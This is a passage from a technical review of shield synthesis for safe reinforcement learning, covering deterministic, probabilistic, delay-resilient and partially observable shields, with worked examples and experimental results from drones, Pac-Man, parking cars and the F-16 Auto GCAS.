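How the agent learned about interventions also affected its performance. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or received penalties for blocked proposals, settled on worse routes. In the smaller grid, an agent trained with heavy penalties instead of a shield never reached the shielded agent's reward.

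These results support the safety claim well, since the theorems predict it and the models fitted the simulations. The evidence on learning speed is weaker, because it consists of learning curves from a few small tasks, and in Seaquest the shield made no difference to learning. A shield plausibly speeds up learning when accidents cut practice short or when the agent learns about several actions from one intervention, as with the rankings.

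### Pruning and looking ahead

Solving a game takes time proportional to its size, and each additional feature multiplies that size. Cano and colleagues encounter this problem with rules for smooth driving, which limit a car's speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes. They describe the car by its position alone and derive the other quantities from successive positions. Calculating speed takes two positions and acceleration takes three, so a rule about the k-th such quantity involves k + 1 consecutive positions. The standard construction stores all of them, so the number of possible histories grows rapidly with k.

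Cano and colleagues prove that a shield needs to store only the last k positions, because the next move supplies the remaining one, and that fewer are not enough in general. They also solve the rules in stages. The program first discards every position from which the car cannot avoid the wall, then every pair of positions that implies too high a speed, and considers accelerations only for what remains. This produces the same maximally permissive shield. In one benchmark, the standard construction took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory, and storing one position fewer reduced this to 1.9 seconds and 0.2 gigabytes. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, only the staged method finished within a minute, taking 24 seconds. Staging helps only when the early stages discard a lot. In a benchmark where they discarded little, it took 6.5 seconds, compared with 5.4 without stages.

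*Online shielding*, which Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues proposed in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), analyses safety while the agent is running instead of solving the whole game in advance. Many agents make real decisions only at certain moments. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until the next junction. While the robot is on its way there, the shield works out which situations the robot could face on arrival, given how others might move in the meantime, and checks each available action for a limited number of steps beyond the junction.

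The Snake agents used shields of this kind, which run their computations while the snake moves between crossings. With a lookahead of up to 17 steps, every computation finished in less than a second. The worst case took about three seconds at 20 steps and minutes at around 30, because the time grows exponentially with the lookahead. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield for a similar multi-agent setting that analysed every state in advance and took about six hours to compute with a lookahead of only ten steps. In a separate test with a simpler learning method and a lookahead of 15 steps, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded agent won 54.

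Online shielding gives a weaker guarantee than solving a safety game. The shield misses a danger just beyond its lookahead, and by the time it detects the danger, no safe action may be left. In the car example, two steps are enough, because a car at speed 2 that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it in the next step. With a top speed of 20, a car that has just accelerated too close to the obstacle can brake for 19 steps before it crashes, so the shield has to look 20 steps ahead. The Snake shields also rely on estimated probabilities of the opponent's moves and tolerate some risk. No upper limit on the computing time is known in advance, so the method suits only agents that can wait or do something harmless until the check is complete.

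### Rules about numbers

The classical construction needs a finite game, so engineers have to divide speeds, temperatures or amounts of money into ranges by hand. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, automate this step for rules that contain numerical comparisons. In their running example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step and the agent answers with a whole number y, under two rules:

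- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x.

Suppose x takes the values 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the agent outputs y values of 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four outputs comply. In the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only permitted value.

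To build such a shield, a program replaces each comparison, such as "y is above 9", with a true-or-false variable. It then works out which combinations of truth values the agent can produce for each kind of input. The result is a finite game that the agent can win exactly when it can win the original game. During operation, the shield translates the agent's number into truth values and checks them against the game's solution. If they don't fit, a solver finds a number that does, and engineers can require the permitted number closest to the agent's.

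Rodríguez and colleagues offer a variant that is faster to compute because it finds one winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. This shield interferes more, because it overrides even a safe answer from the agent if that answer makes different comparisons true from those the strategy prescribes. On 13 specifications from earlier work, the method took 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce a corrected output, compared with 0.56 for the previous method, which handled only linear arithmetic with real numbers.

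It is also harder to prove that a shield will never deadlock when quantities are continuous, because a program cannot check infinitely many states one at a time. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) prove that a program can still verify in advance that every state has a safe action, even for rules that require memory, such as a ban on driving in loops. Their shields did not reduce the agents' success rate in robot navigation or in a simulation with several agents.

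### A tool that derives the shield from the environment

Most researchers who train agents work in Python and have no training in formal modelling. Until recently, to shield an agent they had to write a model in a specialised language, run a command-line program called Tempest and connect its output to their own code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces TempestPy, a Python library that computes a shield and attaches it to an agent, and MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery ground and hostile characters. For these worlds, the user defines the grid, calls one function to generate the model and another to compute the shield, and wraps the training environment in the shield. The generated model is human-readable, but the user doesn't need to read it.

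One test used a classical shield that allows no risk. The agent had to reach a goal while a second character patrolled the grid and tried to catch it. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture effectively, and its reward stayed low throughout training. Another test placed agents near lava on slippery ground that moved them sideways with a probability of 0.1. The shields in this test allowed a risk of 1 or 0.1 percent. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times.

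The current version lists every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small worlds. The automatic translation works because the software already contains the complete rules of the grid. For any other environment, someone has to write the model and a function that maps each of the agent's observations to one of its states.

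## Shields that tolerate a small probability of harm

A classical shield tolerates no risk, so on a wet road it keeps a car parked. Suppose that each time the simplified car from the previous section brakes, there is a 0.05 probability that its tyres slip and its speed doesn't change. At speed 1 and a gap of 3, a braking car hits the obstacle only if the tyres slip three times in a row, which happens once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³ = 0.000125). But the safety game ignores these probabilities. Because the tyres could slip every time, the program marks every state in which the car is moving as unsafe, and the shield never lets the car pull away, however large the gap.

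Heck and colleagues tested a classical shield in a grid of 15 cells with slippery ground and a pit. The shield allowed only 2 percent of the actions of an agent that pursued reward and disregarded safety. Without the shield, the agent fell into the pit with probability 0.125. That may well be too high, but an operator who would accept 0.1 gains nothing from a shield that permits no risk.

The alternative is to set a safety threshold ν and require that the probability of ever reaching a bad state be at most ν. A shield then has to decide which risks to allow, and the three short proofs from the previous section no longer apply.

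### Measuring the risk of an action

The basic quantity is the *minimal risk* V(s), the probability of reaching a bad state from state s if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. It equals 1 in a bad state. In every other state,

V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The sum for a single action is that action's risk, on the assumption that the agent makes no further risky choices. On the wet road at speed 1, the minimal risk at gap d is 0.05ᵈ. Holding speed for one step at a gap of 3 therefore raises the risk from 0.000125 to 0.0025.

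A program can start with V = 0 everywhere except in the bad states and apply the equation repeatedly. The values then approach the true risks from below, so a program that stops early underestimates them. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a guarantee needs an upper bound on the risk, which several newer algorithms provide.

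Whether a shield can meet a risk threshold also depends on the period the threshold covers. An unavoidable 0.1 percent chance of harm at each step becomes a 63 percent chance over 1,000 steps and approaches 100 percent as the steps continue, so no threshold below 100 percent is achievable over an unlimited period. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests calculating the risk over a natural horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

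### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with that of the safest action available in the same state. Their *δ-shield*, with δ between 0 and 1, allows an action if

δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because it always leaves at least the safest action available, while a fixed limit could block every action in some states where all of them are dangerous.

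The ratio is too strict when a risk-free action exists. A parked car has a minimum risk of 0 because it can stay parked, and any multiple of 0 is still 0, so any δ above 0 keeps the car parked, just as a classical shield does. An additive version allows an action if its risk exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed margin, so the car can pull away when the gap in traffic is large enough.

Jansen and colleagues tested δ-shields on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes, then computed the probability of capture within the next ten steps. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduced the largest model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. The share rose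 from 4 to 40 percent with two ghosts and from 1 to 7 percent with three. With four ghosts in the largest maze, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent won a game, although the shielded one scored much better. Ten steps of lookahead were too few to keep the ghosts from encircling the player. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 percent.

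A little tolerance can also help an agent learn. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in which a delivery drone flew near buildings in wind that had a 5 percent chance of pushing it off course on each move. The shields set an absolute limit on each action's minimal risk over the next 20 steps. With a limit of 0, the drone flew all the way around a building. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with a limit of 0 or no shield.

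### How acceptable risks add up

These shields reduce accidents, but they do not guarantee that the total risk stays below a threshold. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still violate the specification with high probability, because each risk calculation assumes the agent will then behave as safely as possible.

A small model by Heck and colleagues illustrates the problem. It can be read as a drone's delivery flight in three legs. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a shortcut, which ends in a crash with probability 0.1, or a risk-free detour. The last leg has only one route, which also has a crash probability of 0.1. The operator tolerates a total risk of 0.2.

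- With no shortcuts, the risk is 0.1.
- With one shortcut, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is acceptable.
- With two shortcuts, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which is too high.

At the start of each of the first two legs, the detour has a risk of 0.1 and the shortcut 0.19, so a δ-shield makes the same decision both times. If δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, the shield allows both shortcuts and the total risk exceeds the threshold. If δ is higher, it blocks both, although one would have been acceptable. An absolute limit of 0.2 on each action also fails, because it allows both shortcuts, each with a risk of 0.19.

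*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar case and nevertheless favours shields that ignore past risks. It objects that the alternative blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped, and that such strict methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute. The objection has some force, since a drone that has survived the first shortcut faces a risk of only 0.19 if it takes the second. But the operator's threshold applies to the risk of the whole flight, assessed before takeoff. Of 1,000 flights that take both shortcuts, about 100 crash on the first leg, 90 on the second and 81 on the third, for a total of about 271. If the operator has promised regulators at most 200 crashes per 1,000 flights, the shield has to count the risks that individual drones have already survived.

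Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter shield that permits an action only if the risk would be acceptable even if every later decision were the worst possible. They rejected it because it can restrict the agent too much or leave it with no permitted action.

A shield with memory solves the problem for this flight by blocking the second shortcut only if the drone took the first. If the agent doesn't choose at random, this rule always keeps the risk within the threshold and never overrules an agent that would have stayed within it anyway.

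### Why no shield can always be both safe and maximally permissive

Memory isn't enough once chance can lead the agent to different places. Heck and colleagues prove this with a model that has a single fork:

1. Chance sends the agent left or right, each with probability 0.5. On either side it can choose a harmless action or a fatal one. The threshold is 0.5.
2. An agent that would take the fatal action only on the left has a risk of 0.5, so it is safe. The same holds for an agent that would take it only on the right. An agent that would take it on both sides has a risk of 1.
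3. A maximally permissive shield never overrules a safe agent. It must therefore allow the fatal action on the left for the sake of the first agent, and on the right for the sake of the second.
4. The shield can base its decision only on the history of the current run and the proposed action. On the left, the first agent and the third have the same history and make the same proposal, so the shield must treat them alike. On the right, the same is true of the second agent and the third.
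5. The shield therefore lets the third agent take the fatal action on both sides, and the risk is 1.

A shield that blocks the fatal action on one side keeps the risk within the threshold, but it overrules one of the two safe agents. A correct decision would require information about what the agent would have done on the side it never reached.

The result holds for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.01, for example, the agent could reach the fork in only 2 percent of runs and be out of danger in all others. Taking the fatal action on one side of the fork then adds a risk of 0.01, and taking it on both sides adds 0.02. The conflict disappears at a threshold of 0 because a safe agent may not take the fatal action on either side, so classical shields can have both properties.

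The theorem does not imply that the conflict arises in every environment, as the three-leg flight shows. The theorem also depends on treating the agent as a black box. If engineers had the agent's complete plan in advance, they could calculate its total risk and reject it if the risk was too high. This calculation is usually impractical for a large neural network in a large environment.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

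A shield that observes only one run has to make assumptions about how the agent would act in situations that the run doesn't reach. Heck and colleagues propose two shields that make opposite assumptions. The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in all those situations, while the *pessimistic shield* assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the *incurred risk*. For each choice, it adds the resulting increase in minimal risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point in the run. The total may not exceed the threshold minus the minimal risk at the start. The pessimistic shield instead tracks *incurred safety*, which measures how much each choice has lowered the maximal risk, the probability of harm if the agent acts as dangerously as possible from then on. This total must be at least the maximal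 risk at the start minus the threshold. When a choice fails the test, either shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

Suppose the agent in the delivery flight tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut. The minimal risk at the start is 0.1, the maximal risk is 0.271, and the threshold is 0.2.

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it considers | Minimal | Maximal |
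| Risk before the choice | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| Risk after the coin toss | 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145 | 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305 |
| Incurred risk or safety | 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405 |
| Requirement | At most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | At least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

The pessimistic shield makes the drone take the detour instead. This lowers the maximal risk to 0.19, so the incurred safety rises to 0.081. This meets the requirement, and the drone is allowed to take the second shortcut.

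The optimistic shield allows the coin toss, and the total risk can then exceed the threshold. Suppose the agent always takes the second shortcut. If the coin chose the first shortcut and the drone survived, the incurred risk rises to 0.045 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0855. If the coin chose the detour, it rises to 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. Both totals are within the budget of 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. The flight's total risk is nevertheless 0.2305, because in each run the shield cannot deduct the share of the budget used in the other.

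Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never overrules a safe agent and that the pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the threshold. Each shield also has a weaker form of the other's guarantee. The optimistic shield intervenes once no safe agent could have made the choices observed so far, and the pessimistic shield stops intervening once no unsafe agent could have made them. At the fork, the optimistic shield allows both fatal actions and the pessimistic shield allows neither.

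### Saturated shields and how to build them

The pessimistic shield is stricter than safety requires. At the fork, a shield could allow the fatal action on the left and block it on the right, for a total risk of exactly 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if allowing any additional agent would make it unsafe. They prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every achievable threshold, and that every such shield allows at least everything the pessimistic shield allows.

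There are usually many saturated shields. One allows the fatal action only on the left, another only on the right, and others divide the risk by allowing it with probability at most p on the left and 1 − p on the right. None is more permissive than another, so the designers have to choose among them by deciding which risks are worth taking.

The *offline* construction bases this decision on a log of what an agent has done or tried to do. It starts from a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through the log one entry at a time, where each entry is a history and the choice the agent made after it. The program provisionally allows the choice and calculates the highest risk that any agent could now reach under the shield. It keeps the permission only if this risk is within the threshold. In the fork, the program allows whichever fatal action, left or right, appears first in the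 log, and rejects the other because allowing both would raise the risk to 1. Unimportant early entries can therefore use up risk that would have been more useful for later ones. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one.

The *online* construction needs no initial log. The shield supervises one episode, and the program then processes the choices the agent proposed. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next episode on.

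Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield during an episode can make it unsafe. At the fork, whichever way a run goes, the update would permit the fatal action on that side just in time for the agent to take it. Each update looks acceptable on its own, but an agent that always chooses the fatal action would cause harm every time.

Both constructions depend on complete histories, so a permission applies only when the same history recurs. A *memoryless* shield uses only the current state. It needs fewer examples and less storage, but it cannot block a second shortcut just for drones that have already taken the first.

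### The experiments of 2026

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four simulated tasks: the slippery corridor, a power manager that must serve requests before a battery runs out, and two drone deliveries with obstacles and other air traffic. Each task had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They tested each agent with three thresholds per task, for a total of 36 combinations. In 50-step episodes, they measured the probability of harm and the share of the agent's actions that each shield allowed.

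Every task had a policy that could avoid all harm, so the original δ-shield behaved exactly like a classical shield. The additive version exceeded the risk threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations across all tasks. For the greedy power manager, it allowed every action even at a threshold of 0.01, leaving the risk at 0.479, the same as without a shield. The offline shield reduced the power manager's risk to 0.010 and still allowed 79 percent of its actions. The classical shield allowed 77 percent, so the gain in freedom was small at such a strict threshold.

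The differences were larger in the smaller drone task. Without a shield, the greedy agent crashed with probability 0.240. Each cell gives its risk under the shield and the share of its actions that the shield allowed:

| Shield | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (safe) | 0.000; 20.7% | 0.000; 20.7% | 0.000; 20.7% |
| Pessimistic (safe) | 0.000; 20.7% | 0.000; 20.7% | 0.000; 20.7% |
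| Memoryless (safe) | 0.000; 20.8% | 0.000; 20.8% | 0.054; 23.9% |
| Online (safe) | 0.009; 21.4% | 0.049; 25.4% | 0.160; 53.8% |
| Offline (safe) | 0.010; 21.8% | 0.050; 25.9% | 0.200; 65.6% |
| Additive δ (no guarantee) | 0.001; 21.1% | 0.001; 21.1% | 0.240; 100% |
| Optimistic (no guarantee) | 0.161; 59.1% | 0.234; 81.3% | 0.242; 100% |

The values for the online and optimistic shields come from simulation and vary slightly by chance, which is why one of them is above the unshielded agent's risk. Despite its theoretical appeal, the optimistic shield left the risk at 0.161 with a threshold of 0.01. The pessimistic shield was no better than the classical one. Only the constructed shields made much use of the tolerance, and the greedy agent used nearly all the risk that the offline shield allowed. An operator should therefore expect a threshold of 0.05 to mean about 50 crashes per 1,000 flights.

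Tests with the other agents revealed a weakness of the constructed shields. The timid drone crashed with probability 0.014 without any shield, far below the threshold of 0.2, yet the offline shield blocked about 15 percent of its actions. It blocked the same share at a threshold of 0.05, so the limiting factor was probably the log, which didn't contain every history the agent could produce, even with a million recorded steps. Neither the offline nor the memoryless shield is best for every agent. The random drone rarely repeats a history, and the offline shield allowed 72 percent of its actions, no more than the classical shield. The memoryless shield allowed 81 percent at a threshold of 0.2, because it can apply what it has permitted in a state to every later visit.

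In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps. Computing the minimal risks took less than a second per task. With the greedy agents, the simulations ran at 2,200 to 2,900 decisions per second with a classical shield, 1,600 to 2,300 with an offline shield and 700 to 1,800 with an online one. Longer episodes slow the online shield. In the smaller drone task, its speed fell from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. That is still only about 3 milliseconds per decision on average, though the slowest decisions could take much longer. The constructed shields used up to 432 megabytes of additional memory, compared with at most about 10 for the classical shield.

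### Agents that declare their risks in advance

The impossibility theorem assumes that the shield learns nothing about what the agent would do elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remove this assumption by making the agent divide up its risk in advance. Each state comes with a limit on the risk the agent may still take. With every action, the agent declares a limit for each possible next state. The shield accepts the declaration if the average of these limits, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, doesn't exceed the current limit, and if no limit is below the minimal risk of its state.

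At the fork, the agent starts with 0.5. It can declare 1 for the left and 0 for the right, since these average 0.5, and it may then take the fatal action on the left but not on the right. It can also declare the reverse, or 0.5 for each side, which lets it take the fatal action with probability 0.5 on either side. No declaration lets it take the fatal action with certainty on both sides.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every agent trained under these rules stays within the threshold. They also prove that, if the minimal risks are exact, the best such agent earns as much reward as the best safe agent without the shield. The method doesn't suit a finished black-box system, because the agent has to learn to make the declarations. The additional numbers can also slow learning.

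In experiments, the shielded agents stayed within the threshold throughout training. The tasks included a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a threshold of 0.01. The shielded agents usually learned only slightly more slowly than unshielded ones, but much more slowly in two tasks where they had to find a way around lava instead of taking the direct route. They clearly outperformed two standard methods that train an agent to respect a limit without blocking its actions.

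All these calculations require the probabilities of the next states, which engineers often have to estimate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates them while the agent explores and computes the shield from the estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampled data to compute a shield that meets the threshold with a stated level of confidence. Instead of using a model, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, train a second neural network to predict the harm that actions will cause. Their bound on the expected harm depends on how accurate those predictions are.

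## Shields for physical systems, imperfect models and late sensors

An aircraft's position, speed and controls vary continuously, so no program can list every state the aircraft might reach, and dividing the values into ranges soon produces too many combinations. Könighofer and colleagues also note that no algorithm can always compute a maximally permissive enforcer for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Engineers therefore work only with simple dynamics or accept an enforcer that blocks more than it has to.

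### A trusted backup controller

In 2001 Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, which lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify. They pair it with a simpler, verified backup and a rule for switching between the two. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses the long-proven control laws of the 747.

The switching rule depends on the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The backup must take over while the system is still in this region, so the rule must allow for anything the untrusted controller could do before the next check. The car from the first section approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second, can slow down by 5 metres per second each second, and checks its situation once a second. Its backup brakes. If the untrusted controller can accelerate by 3 metres per second each second, the car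 could travel 21.5 metres before the next check and would then need 52.9 metres to stop from 23 metres per second. The backup must therefore take over at any gap below 74.4 metres. A shield that examines each proposed command can allow "hold speed" at any gap above 60 metres.

A shield replaces a single decision, while a Simplex backup usually keeps control until the system is well inside the recovery region again. The backup also determines how much freedom the untrusted controller has. A backup that can steer around an obstacle has a larger recovery region than one that can only brake, but it is harder to verify.

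### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has flown a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed it. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fail to notice the ground approaching.

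The system repeats three steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a standard escape now, rolling until the wings are level and then pulling up hard.
2. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, to which it adds a safety margin.
3. If the path clears the margin, it does nothing. Otherwise it flies the escape and then returns control to the pilot.

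The designers ranked their goals as "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collisions", in that order. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that endangered them or kept interrupting low-level flights. The ranking also explains why the escape starts only after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

By 2019, when the system reached the newer F-35, its developers credited it with saving eight pilots and seven F-16s. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft pulled itself out of a steep dive. Such cases are good evidence that the escape works when a pilot doesn't react, but they don't measure how often the system takes control unnecessarily. A late trigger makes unwanted activations less likely but leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path.

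In 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but according to the US research agency DARPA, they never had to during the dogfights.

### Limiting how fast a safety margin shrinks

A *control barrier function* allows smaller corrections than a complete change of controller. Engineers choose a function h of the state that measures the safety margin and equals zero at the edge of the safe region. A filter then permits only actions that satisfy

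dh/dt ≥ −α · h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. From the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the proposal.

Suppose a robot is 10 metres from an obstacle, must stay at least 2 metres away and can set its speed directly. The margin h is 8 metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.5 × 8 = 4 metres per second. If the agent proposes to approach at 6 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 4, but it leaves a proposal of 3 unchanged.

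If the robot always moves at the highest permitted speed, its margin after t seconds is 8 · e^(−0.5t). The gap is 4.9 metres after two seconds and 3.1 metres after four, and it never reaches 2. For any barrier function h, the condition implies that h is always at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so a positive margin stays positive.

The choice of α determines when the filter intervenes and how abruptly. If the robot approaches steadily at 6 metres per second, the figures are:

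| α (per second) | Gap at which the filter starts to slow the robot | Braking required at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 m | 3 m/s² |
| 1 | 8 m | 6 m/s² |
| 2 | 5 m | 12 m/s² |

Few cars can brake at 12 m/s². A vehicle that cannot change its speed at once may be physically unable to meet the condition, so engineers have to include the braking distance in h. The filter must also run often enough. A robot that sets its speed to 4 metres per second and doesn't check again for three seconds travels 12 metres and hits the obstacle.

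Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses only *affine* barrier functions, which are weighted sums of the state variables plus a constant. These are easy to compute, but the resulting filter is safe only if engineers make it overly conservative.

At every step, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, respects all limits for a fixed number of steps and ends in a state that a known controller can keep safe, such as standing still. The system executes only the first action, and then the filter searches again. If a later search finds nothing, the system follows the rest of the last successful plan, which still ends safely. The filter needs a plan at the start, an accurate model and enough computing power to solve an optimisation problem in time for each decision.

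### A parking shield compared with an emergency brake

Coarse ranges can be good enough when speeds are low. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba built δ-shields for a simulated car that parks itself among pedestrians. A δ-shield limits an action's risk relative to that of the safest action. He had a detailed simulation of the car but no access to its equations, so he ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of pedal setting and speed to estimate the transition probabilities of an MDP with steps of 2 metres and 2 metres per second. The pedestrians in the model move at random, children more erratically than adults.

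Every pedestrian near the car gets a separate shield, and the car may take only actions that all the shields allow. This keeps each model small, but in principle one shield could require the car to accelerate while another requires it to brake. That never happened in the experiments, because braking hard at low speed is almost always safe.

Cano Córdoba compared the shields with an automatic emergency brake, which reacts to the expected time to a collision. He used 20 arrangements of pedestrians and simulated each for 20 seconds:

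| | Emergency brake only | Shields only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 4.07 m | 3.95 m |
| Average use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Average jerk (change in acceleration) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | – | 8% |

The shields kept about the same distance with gentler driving, probably because they react earlier. The evidence for gentler driving is modest, since jerk varied more between runs than between methods. Adding the shields to the emergency brake more than halved the time the emergency brake was active, but the car used the brake pedal more than with either device alone. Two enforcers together can therefore make a system more cautious than either would alone.

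### When observations arrive late

Critics of shielding object that a shield's guarantees depend on how accurate its model is. Models often wrongly assume that the shield knows the current state. Sensors, networks and computers introduce delays, so a car's shield may be using a pedestrian's position from a second ago.

A delay does no harm if the environment can respond to each command in only one way, because the shield can calculate the present state from the old observation and the commands it has issued since. It can't do this for a pedestrian, who may walk in any direction. In one of Cano Córdoba's models, a pedestrian can walk up to 1 metre every half second, so with a delay of three such steps, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 3 metres of the observed position.

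A *delay-resilient shield* permits an action only if it is safe in every state the system could be in by now. The program constructs it one step of delay at a time:

1. It solves the ordinary safety game without delay.
2. For a delay of one step, it considers each possible observation together with the action taken since. It lists the states that could have resulted and permits only actions that the undelayed shield allows in all of them.
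3. It derives the shield for two steps of delay from the shield for one step, and so on. After each round, it also removes actions that would leave the agent with no permitted action later.

The resulting shield is maximally permissive for the given delay, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of past actions the shield must store.

Cano Córdoba tested two criteria for choosing a post-shield's replacement actions. One favours states that remain safe under the longest possible delay, the other favours states as many moves as possible from danger. He proves that the two can disagree by any amount, although they usually picked the same action in his experiments. In a grid world, a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. The averages for games of 2,000 steps were:

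| Shield | Treasures: no delay | Treasures: delay of 3 | Interventions: no delay | Interventions: delay of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | 50.1 | 30.2 | 117.4 | 182.2 |
| Post-shield, longest tolerable delay | 41.3 | 27.5 | 85.0 | 122.7 |
| Post-shield, greatest distance from danger | 42.5 | 26.8 | 90.9 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected between a third and two fifths fewer treasures. The post-shields intervened less often because their replacement actions moved the robot further from danger, but these actions also moved it away from treasures.

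Cano Córdoba then ran tests in the driving simulator CARLA, where he made the standard automated driver more reckless. No test ended in a collision. In one scenario, another car approached the same junction and could brake or accelerate at any time. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield intervened and the longer it stayed active. It often switched on and off several times because the dangerous behaviour it guarded against didn't occur. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds without a delay and 167 seconds with a 1.5-second delay.

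This reply to the objection keeps a formal guarantee as long as the delay never exceeds the assumed maximum and the model includes everything the other road users might do. To meet the second condition, Cano Córdoba overstated the cars' acceleration and understated their braking power. Even so, rounding errors occasionally took the car into states for which the shield had no safe action. The guarantee did not apply then, although the car still avoided a collision.

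### When sensors don't reveal the state

Some facts are missing from the observations. A robot's sensors may not detect what is behind a corner, however fast they are. The usual model is a *partially observable* MDP, in which several states can produce the same observation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield for agents that can't fully observe the system's state. The shield keeps a list of all the states the system could be in and updates it after each action and observation. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, it can still avoid harm from every state on the updated list. In one test, a robot had to reach an exit before a faster pursuer caught it. When the pursuer might have been close by, the shield blocked two of the moves and the robot scanned the area instead, which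 shortened the list.

The shield doesn't need probabilities, because the rule allows no risk and a list of possible states is enough to decide whether harm is avoidable. Engineers only have to specify which transitions and observations are possible. If the model includes transitions that never happen, the shield still prevents harm but may be stricter than necessary. If the model omits a real transition, the guarantee no longer holds.

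Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid-based tasks for 5,000 episodes each, in which an agent could break the rule at most once per episode. They also tested what happens when the shield is removed after 1,000 episodes. The average numbers of violations per task were:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
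| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

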